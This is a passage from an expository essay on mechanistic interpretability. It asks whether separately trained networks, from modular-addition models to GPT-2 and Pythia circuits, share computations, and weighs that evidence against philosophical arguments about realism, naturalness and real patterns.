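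The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 (at 240 degrees) and 6 (at 180) lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling this gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2, the correct answer for 8 + 6. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is near the centre in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling gives 30 degrees, or 1. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. This requires an absolute value, which ordinary layers compute easily, but no multiplication of inputs.

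The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

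This weakness also helps to tell the algorithms apart. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza score smaller when the inputs are far apart on the circle. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between the inputs, on a scale where 1 means complete independence. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They concluded that small changes in design or starting weights can lead networks to different algorithms on the same data, and that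 one network can run several at once.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first fact restricts it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers with the same remainder.

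On their account, each neuron is active when the answer lies in some region of its circle. Each circle orders the numbers differently, so its regions contain different sets of candidates, and the correct answer is the one supported on every circle. These sets are only "approximate cosets", made up of numbers that lie close together on one circle, because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors that would allow sets based on exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, and the networks they trained used about that many.

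The clock and the pizza would then be like two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. McCracken and colleagues support this with results from networks of one to four layers, including transformers and simpler networks without attention. Nearly all first-layer neurons followed a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. In the simpler networks, replacing every neuron with such waves left the accuracy at 100%. Later layers of the transformers also needed a wave in the sum of the two numbers. They could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers use every available circle instead of a few.

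Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim, that the clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues described it is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each network, they studied all the first-layer neurons belonging to one circle together, just before the nonlinear function. In both, the activity formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. Adding the two points, as the pizza algorithm does, produces this shape. In a network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, the activity instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus needs four dimensions, and the disc is a projection of it.

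The 2023 measurements may still be correct, because they concern the outputs, while the newer ones concern the first layer after attention. Whether the networks run different algorithms depends partly on which layers or outputs we examine and how much detail we count as part of the algorithm.

### Two readings of the same card-shuffling networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, roughly a set in which any two elements combine to give another element of the set. The 120 shuffles of five cards also form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on several groups and proposed that they all use one family of solutions. Each solution assigns every element a matrix, and multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition,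 the matrices are rotations, and multiplying rotations adds their angles, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

Most groups have several sets of matrices that work this way, and the networks differed in which ones they used. For addition modulo 113, each set corresponds to a circle, and four training runs chose these:

| Run | Circles used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
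| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only circle 56 appears in two runs. If every run had picked its circles at random from the 56 available, we would expect about 1.3 matches among the six pairs of runs. The networks therefore agree on the family of solutions but, as far as four runs can show, their choices of circles match no more than chance would predict. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because nothing in the task favors one circle over another. Since 113 is prime, we can turn any circle into any other by renumbering the inputs, without changing the rules of addition. For card shuffles, the sets of matrices differ in size, so the choice between them is more than a matter of numbering.

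Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found that the networks track cosets, which for shuffles can be sets such as "all the shuffles that move the top card to third place". If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves whatever card is in third place to fifth, then together they move the top card to fifth place. A network that tracks enough facts of this kind can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

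It is unsurprising that both readings found support, because any quantity that depends only on where one card goes equals a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from one of the sets of matrices, which mathematicians call the standard one. A neuron that tracks the top card will therefore look like it uses the standard matrices if we test for them. To choose between the readings, we have to look at how the network combines its neurons as well as what each neuron responds to. McCracken and colleagues think the coset reading has refuted the earlier one. They conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but their evidence covers only modular addition and shuffles.

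### The level at which networks agree

The answer to whether networks trained on modular addition compute alike varies with the level of description:

| Level of description | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes |
| The abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The steps that combine the two numbers | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes for networks with attention, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
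| The shape of first-layer activity | A disc in three designs, a torus in a fourth |
| The circles used | About as often as chance |

Any two networks that have learned to add will agree if we describe them abstractly enough, but separately trained networks will almost always differ if we describe them in enough detail. A claim that networks compute alike therefore needs to specify a level of description, and anyone who treats agreement as evidence of a network's real parts also needs a reason to think that this level reveals them.

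Some levels of description are more useful than others. The pizza formula predicts which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong, while the description "it adds" does not. But several levels can be useful for different predictions, and the next section discusses whether the patterns at each level could all be real.

### Counting the explanations of one network

The disputes so far compare networks, but a single network can also have several rival explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the standard tests. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output on XOR, the task from the start of this section, where the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough that they could list its possible explanations, which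 they did in two ways.

The first method searches for circuits by testing every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed. This search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activity at every step, for a total of 45,543 readings.

The second method starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on one input, replace the activity of some neurons with their activity on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two of the 56 algorithms that fit the network's depth. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to an algorithm's steps that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for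 each algorithm.

Adding neurons made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect was no longer significant beyond four gates. Large language models have many more neurons but also learn many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether they would have more or fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

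Some of these explanations differ only in unimportant ways. Méloux and colleagues didn't count swapping 0 and 1 as a new reading, but they did count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. Even so, two different algorithms passed a causal test in one network. A lack of data can't explain this, because the researchers had every weight and could test every combination of inputs. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a network. But the argument from agreement does need one, because its third premise is that one decomposition is correct.

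### Circuits in pretrained language models

Several studies from 2026 tested whether the same thing happens in language models trained on ordinary text. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested GPT-2 on a standard task. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, and should favour "Mary" over "John" as the next word. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its components and searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

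The first two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right answer every time. They had only 96 connections in common, about 4% of all those in either set, though this is roughly twice the 46 or so expected for two random sets of the same sizes. Chen and colleagues also found a set of just three connections that could do the task, and they could still find good sets after removing any one of the three. They conclude that language models have many mechanisms for one task, and that a circuit found by such a search is only one of them.

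This evidence might overstate how many mechanisms the intact model uses. A search through an enormous number of possible subnetworks might assemble one that does the task even if the full model never works that way. A result from Chen and colleagues makes this more plausible. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although more than 90% of the second set remained. If the second set were an independent mechanism, we might expect it to keep working. Perhaps it depends on the 96 missing connections, or the other connections interfere with it.

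In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of the variety is superficial. They gave five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must continue with D. They searched for a circuit three times for each model in each of five conditions, four word-frequency bands and a control, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger. If we compared only structure, we might conclude that the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

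But the circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so the search seems to pick one of many equivalent sets. To check that their method could find a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. The method detected that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

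These two studies agree that a task doesn't have a single circuit. They interpret this differently, perhaps because Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little in common, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found a common core in circuits that had not been selected to differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues' evidence for one mechanism is also limited to copying and a smaller test on grammar, and they did not look for differences between features inside a component. Their results also depend on the level of detail. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

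*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example of a task to the next but not specific to the task. Removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

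Some mechanisms that look separate may be parts of one sum. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone.

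The neurons' effects were roughly additive, however, so two such subsets need not be two mechanisms. If a model barely prefers one answer, any few neurons that push the other way can change its answer. This would fit Yavuz's observation that separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

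Yavuz also shows how weak an ordinary causal test can be. In a task about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other questions made no difference. The preference depended on those neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

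### Agreement about the question but not the answer

Researchers cannot yet list all the computations of a large model, so they look for indirect signs of whether agreement between models is related to reasoning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded each model's activity at the last word of each problem. They then compared the activity of 14 of the models in all 91 possible pairs, mainly by centered kernel alignment (CKA).

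If models agree because they represent reality correctly, they should agree most on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang found the reverse. CKA was 0.897 for the problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 for those that at least 10 solved. The gap in CKA stayed about the same when they added two models of about 70 billion parameters. A measure based on nearest neighbours also gave higher agreement on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). They also ruled out the explanation that similar answers produce similar activity. Pairs that gave different answers to a problem had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

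The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, almost absent for everyday situations, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while other subjects allow many ways to reach the right answer. They also suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of hard problems, which would make their activity more alike. Attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, but this is only a correlation. Usama and Chang proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and both still need independent tests.

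Agreement also depended on where in the network they looked. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models agreeing on how to encode a problem but disagreeing on how to answer it. The size of the drop is uncertain, because they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. A low CKA also doesn't show that two models reason differently, because, as earlier sections explained, a few very active neurons or a different packing of the same features can lower it.

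Their causal test is also weak evidence for their conclusion that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would be right. It was 66% accurate on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier found little shared information. When they removed the directions it relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Removing directions that carry so little information should not change many answers, whatever the models do elsewhere.

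The untrained baseline limits what any of the high scores can show. Models with random weights had higher CKA than trained ones, as already mentioned, and also had more nearest neighbours in common (an overlap of 0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang take this to mean that models start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less alike. Chance alone can also produce high scores. By the formula from the section on measuring similarity, two unrelated tables of random numbers with 3,000 neurons and 200 inputs would score about 0.94. The activity of real models behaves as if it came from fewer neurons, so its baseline is lower, but a score of 0.897 on 201 hard problems is not strong evidence of agreement by itself. The gap between hard and easy problems is more informative, since both groups contain about 200 problems. It counts against the idea that agreement is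 a sign of getting things right, at least outside mathematics.

### Comparing computations without describing them

Sun and Toneva's test, which separated networks that sort a list from networks that count its entries, compares computations more directly. Sun and Toneva start from the idea that two networks share an interpretation if every network that one interpretation fits is also one that the other fits. Their procedure approximates this without anyone having to write an interpretation down:

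1. For each of the two networks, find the components that play no part in the task.
2. Make variants of each network by changing those components, on the assumption that this leaves its algorithm as it was.
3. Check whether the representations of a network are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network.
4. Repeat this many times, in both directions.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. If they use different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score called congruity:

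congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here n is the number of rounds, each with one test in each direction, and s is the number of tests in which the network's own variant was closer. With 100 rounds there are 200 tests. If the network's own variant is closer in 100 of them, the score is 1, and if it is closer in all 200, the score is 0.

In the task where Sun and Toneva knew the algorithms, the four that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count. They then turned to the John and Mary task. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve it with a consistent circuit, which differs from GPT-2's. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one with the same interpretation.

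The procedure avoids having to describe the algorithm, but its first step requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no single set of irrelevant components, since different circuits in GPT-2 leave out different connections. Researchers who started from different circuits would make different variants and might get different scores for the same pair of networks. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one had what they call pathological consequences. Their test therefore measures whether two networks compute alike at a level that we have to choose.

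## Judging whether agreement makes a decomposition real

Sun and Toneva's test leaves the analyst to choose the level of description. Someone who believes that networks have real parts might reply that the right level is the one at which separately trained networks agree. Suppose the same features do recur in many networks, even after controlling for shared data, design and tools. We still have to ask whether those features are real, and philosophers were debating similar questions long before anyone trained a neural network.

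A feature might be real in the sense that it corresponds to a real property of the world, as "harbour" does, or in the sense that it is a real part of the network, so that any correct decomposition has to include it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives an example that separates the two. The English word "dragon" and its Portuguese counterpart have almost the same place in their languages' vector spaces, near the words for "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons. A network could still have a real dragon feature. The argument from agreement needs features to be real parts of the network, but philosophers designed most of the arguments below to show that something in the world is real.

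### Detecting one thing in several ways

In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and their rough agreement persuaded many scientists who had doubted that molecules exist. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, examines the general method of using several means of determination to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. Philosophers call a result robust if these different means agree on it. Eronen holds, in *Robust Realism for the Life Sciences*, that we are justified in believing something is real if we have several independent ways of measuring, detecting or deriving it.

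The argument depends on the methods being independent. If molecules didn't exist, Perrin's methods would all have had to go wrong for different reasons and still agree. We can test a new method's independence by asking whether it would have given a different result if a particular rival explanation were true. If stray currents had been moving Perrin's particles, the estimate from the colour of the sky would not have matched the estimate from the particles. By contrast, five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) could all find the same entry even if the network never uses it, because all five reward descriptions with few active entries and the entry might merely shorten the description.

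If we treat each network as an instrument for measuring the world, agreement between networks is evidence that something in the world makes harbours alike. It doesn't show how any one network divides up its activity, just as two thermometers can agree on the temperature when one contains mercury and the other an electrical resistor. To show that a feature is a real part of a network, we need to study that network with several methods. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by recording their activity, analysing their weights and building a version by hand. Each check could have failed when the others succeeded. Together they are better evidence that the detectors are real parts of InceptionV1 than the presence of similar neurons in three other networks.

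Khalili, who combines several recent accounts of this kind, sets a stricter standard. He holds that we may take properties of a certain type as real insofar as *only they* can be inferred from evidence obtained in a variety of independent ways. Any recording of our two-neuron layer that reveals the cat and car directions reveals their sum and difference equally well, so the layer's two-dimensional space meets the standard but neither pair of directions does. Experiments on the later layers might show which directions the network uses, but they can't always do so, since two different algorithms passed a causal test in one of the XOR networks.

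### The lesson of the ether

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. The usual argument for this view is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. We could argue similarly that it would be a miracle for many networks to agree with one another and succeed if their representations didn't match reality.

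Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) argues that neither the truth of a theory nor the existence of the things it refers to explains its success in the way realists need. Early chemists' theories of atoms did badly, although atoms exist. Nineteenth-century optics did very well with an ether that filled space and carried light waves, although there is no ether. Even James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether's existence was beyond doubt. So able investigators can agree on a successful theory whose central object doesn't exist.

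This example is weaker against the case we have granted, because nineteenth-century physicists read one another's work, so their agreement was no more independent than that of networks trained on the same web pages. Realists have also replied to Laudan directly. Hardin and Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), which Huh and colleagues cite, suggests that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms don't refer, or that a more generous account of reference would let terms such as "ether" refer after all.

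Another reply, from John Worrall in 1989, is that the mathematical structure of successful theories survives even when the objects they describe turn out not to exist. Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects by thinking about vibrations in the ether, and physicists still use the equations. This reply suits Huh and colleagues, because a kernel is also a structure of relations. Claiming only that structure survives makes convergent realism easier to defend, but a realist who does so can no longer use the argument to single out features, because rotating the axes leaves the kernel unchanged.

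### Putnam's permutation and Lewis's joints

Relations alone settle even less than this suggests. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that we can reinterpret every word in a language without changing which sentences are true. Imagine a world with only a cat, a car and a boat, in which the cat and the car move and the boat doesn't. Now replace the cat with the car, the car with the boat and the boat with the cat in everything the words stand for:

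| Word | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Tib" | the cat | the car |
| "Argo" | the boat | the cat |
| "moves" | true of the cat and the car | true of the car and the boat |

"Tib moves" is true on both readings, and "Argo moves" is false on both. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, because each object has the same stand-in wherever it occurs. So the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to, however complete our theory is. Putnam argued that it doesn't help to add that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, because this is just more theory, and we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. His argument is similar to the one in the first section, where we change the axes of a layer and adjust the weights that follow to undo the change.

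David Lewis answered Putnam in two papers, published in 1983 and 1984, by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, in that things that have them are genuinely alike. The most natural are those that a finished physics would list, perhaps including mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. When two interpretations fit our use of a word equally well, the correct one assigns it the more natural property. Lewis held that this is a fact about the world that constrains interpretation whether or not anyone states it, so it isn't just another sentence that Putnam could reinterpret.

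Ramidi and Scharp use an example of Nelson Goodman's that shows why Lewis needed a constraint from outside language. An object is *grue* if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects the emeralds that miners dig up in 2060 to be blue. A complicated definition isn't enough reason to dismiss "grue". If we define *bleen* with the colours swapped, then green means grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050, so each pair of words is complicated when defined in terms of the other. The same is true of our small layer, where "cat plus car" is a mixture of cat and car, but cat is half of "cat plus car" plus half of "cat minus car".

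Naturalness could break these ties. It favours green over grue and, presumably, "cat" over "cats plus cars". It also counts against "cat and car together", which takes longer to define than "cat" or "car", so it might settle whether a dictionary should have two entries or three, which a layer's statistics could not. But Lewis's rule applies only to interpretations that otherwise fit equally well. If the later layers treat the combination as a unit, the three-entry list fits better, and naturalness cannot be used to reject it. Naturalness is also hard to compare in practice, because a definition of "harbour" in terms of mass and charge would be too long for anyone to check against a rival's.

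Convergence might show which properties are natural, since natural properties ought to support prediction and networks learn to predict. If learners with very different senses and needs all settled on "green" and none on "grue", naturalness would explain their agreement well. When the learners are similar, shared interests explain agreement just as well. Ramidi and Scharp describe John Locke's experiment in which someone warms one hand, cools the other and puts both in water at room temperature, which feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Networks that learned from people's reports would agree on which things are hot, even though their agreement would partly reflect how people sense temperature.

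Using convergence as a test of naturalness also raises what Page, in *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints*, describes as the problem of the independent criterion. We cannot check a way of dividing things up directly against the world's own divisions without assuming we already know them, so we need some other sign of a match and a reason to trust it. Researchers could test whether convergence picks out natural properties in physics, where we have separate reasons to think mass and charge are natural, but success there might not carry over to everyday categories.

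### Several patterns can be real at once

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing them item by item. Suppose a picture has 1,000 dots, each black or white, so a full list takes 1,000 bits. One person describes it as plain stripes with errors in 10% of the dots. The stripes take 20 bits to specify and the errors take about 469 (1,000 times the entropy of a 10% chance), for a total of 489. Another person describes it as more elaborate stripes with 5% errors, which takes 200 bits for the stripes and about 286 for the errors, for a total of 486. Both descriptions are about half as long as the full list, so both patterns count as real. The two people disagree about which dots are errors, and on Dennett's view there may be no further fact that makes either of them right.

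For the networks that learned modular addition, "it adds" and the pizza formula both describe real patterns. They don't compete, because the first is a coarser description of the same process. Networks can therefore agree at one level and differ at another, and both levels can be real.

A dictionary with entries for cat and car and a dictionary that adds "cat and car together" divide the same activity differently, and which is shorter depends on how often the two appear together. Dennett's standard could count both as real. A weakness of the standard is that a description's length depends on the language we write it in. For a large enough body of data, the choice of language makes little difference to the total, but it could decide a near-tie such as 489 against 486 bits. So even if agreement between networks shows that a pattern is real, it doesn't follow that the pattern is the only one.

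### Natural and convergent abstractions

If many patterns are real, we would like to know which ones learners will find. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which motivates Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents, is that the world itself supports brief summaries that are useful in many contexts, and that a wide range of minds will converge on them. The standard example is a gas, which contains an enormous number of molecules but can be described well enough for most predictions by a few quantities such as temperature and volume.

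Critics object that physics leaves some of the choices open even here. To calculate a gas's entropy, we count the arrangements of molecules compatible with what we can measure. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so we first have to divide their range into cells, and nothing in the molecules fixes the size of the cells. That choice matters little, because halving every cell adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences unchanged. The choice of which quantities to measure matters more. If a container holds two very similar kinds of molecule, someone who can tell them apart will calculate a larger entropy of mixing than someone who can't. A defender can accept this and say that the summary is objective once we have fixed what the observers can measure, but the hypothesis was supposed to cover observers who can measure different things.

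The online essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a less ambitious rival, which compares learners to evolving animals. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all needed to swim fast. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid and octopuses, which lack one, hunt in the same sea with entirely different bodies. Likewise, the essay argues, learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, and a change in either could break the agreement. One pressure, toward brief descriptions, applies to every physical system because computation uses energy. An exact physical description of an apple needs about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful are often enough if we treat it as a single object. The hypothesis therefore predicts that even aliens would have something like the concept of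 an object, but would have "chair" or "promise" only if they studied human life.

The essay's best example comes from image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers give normal photographs the same labels as people do, but a change that people can barely see can make one label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required their answers to be consistent across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. The human-like concept seems to depend on this consistency requirement as well as on the photographs. It also follows that two systems can agree on every ordinary input and still have different concepts, so a test of convergence should include inputs designed to tell them apart.

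Readers of the essay disputed how much the two hypotheses differ. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are close to universal, so convergence under shared pressures is much the same thing as natural abstraction. Another pointed out that colours close together in red-green-blue coding are often far apart when coded by hue, saturation and lightness. What counts as a cluster therefore depends on the space, and natural clusters require a natural space. A third replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid choosing a space. If a set of dots comes from a mixture of two sources, a smooth and reversible distortion of the picture can hide the clusters without destroying the information about which source each dot came from.

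This last reply seems right about whether information survives a change of coordinates, but it doesn't show that every learner will extract the information, or how a learner will divide it into parts. The two hypotheses therefore still make different predictions. If abstractions are natural, learners that predict the same things well should agree even when their architectures and objectives differ, whereas if abstractions are only convergent, some of those differences should break the agreement.

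### Systems of use, relations and content

Several papers from 2026 accept that networks share structure but reject the Platonic account of it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the biological idea of an Umwelt, the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and neither their vision nor ours is more correct. Bosch and colleagues argue that if all good systems approach a single best representation, the remaining differences should be noise or failure, but they find that the differences are systematic. For example, evolutionary distance between species predicts how similarly their brain areas connect, and most standard image classifiers rely more on texture, while people rely more on overall shape.

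This evidence counts against convergence among all capable systems, but Huh and colleagues claim it only for systems that learn to do many things well, and a bee is a specialist. Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not see as we do. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. Researchers can carry out their other proposal, which is to train networks on material that is much less human, such as smells or echolocation, and find out where the agreement stops. Photographs, captions and the usual architectures all come from a human Umwelt, so the present evidence covers only a small part of the range of possible Umwelten.

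*Convergence Without Understanding* goes further and describes the agreement that survives training as a residue of shared architecture and data statistics, not evidence of a common model of reality. The paper draws an analogy to the similar edge detectors in the early visual areas of many mammals, which it attributes to universal statistical properties of natural images. This analogy is in tension with its claim. Those properties are presumably facts about how light falls on objects, so a shared response to them is at least partly a response to the world.

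Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that Huh and colleagues do not distinguish. These are that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first and reject the last. They explain the shared structure by noting that people who describe a hike use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because those things occur together in their experience, and that their photographs contain the same combinations. On this account, the world is one cause of the shared structure, but only the world as people encounter it. The last claim, as Ramidi and Scharp understand it, may be stronger than Huh and colleagues need, because Huh and colleagues allow in a footnote that the Platonic reality might just be the joint probabilities of observations, with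 no true state of the world behind them.

*Reality and Practice* develops this thinner reading with ideas from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It treats the Platonic part of Huh and colleagues' account as optional, because their mathematics needs only kernels and co-occurrence statistics. On its account, categories are useful compressions held together by family resemblance, and networks are converging on a "relational system of use" that changes with human practice. If so, models trained on text from different decades should agree less than models trained on text from the same decade, and more data shouldn't remove the gap.

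"Relational" can also be understood in more than one way. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks share local rather than global structure, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures they compared differ both in how large a region they cover and in whether they compare the identities of neighbours or the distances to them. The contrast might therefore be more between relations and distances than between local and global structure.

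Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that would remain even if networks agreed perfectly. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the pattern represents dogs and that the network is mistaken about the horse. But the pattern correlates better with "dog or badly lit horse", and if it represents that, the network makes no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Comparing networks doesn't solve it, because two networks that both confuse badly lit horses with dogs will agree about the horses too.

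Landau and Keren look for the missing criterion in function. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and in living things this function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp, has no evolutionary history, so on these theories his states would represent nothing. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can also acquire functions by learning, once its internal states reliably help it to succeed. Training might then give networks' states determinate content. To find that content, researchers would have to identify the states that carry it, show how later parts of the network use them, and explain how they contribute to the network's successes and failures. This method is much closer to work on circuits than to comparing kernels.

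Landau and Keren also treat the chance similarities that Gröger and colleagues corrected for as a practical case of the disjunction problem. These seem to be different problems. Calibration can show that two networks' agreement is not due to chance, but the pattern they share would still fit both "dog" and "dog or badly lit horse".

### What each verdict predicts

A network might have exactly one real decomposition, several, or none that is real apart from an interpreter. We should expect something different in each case when researchers vary their methods or their networks.

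| Verdict | Different methods on one network | Different networks |
|---|---|---|
| One real decomposition | Lists of features become more alike as tools improve, even when the tools make different assumptions | May share the list or not, since each could have its own |
| Several real decompositions | Methods settle on a few stable lists, each useful for different predictions | Agree at some levels, or within clusters that share data and pressures |
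| None apart from an interpreter | Lists keep changing with the analyst's assumptions and never settle | May share whole spaces, but share a list of features only when analysts use the same criterion |

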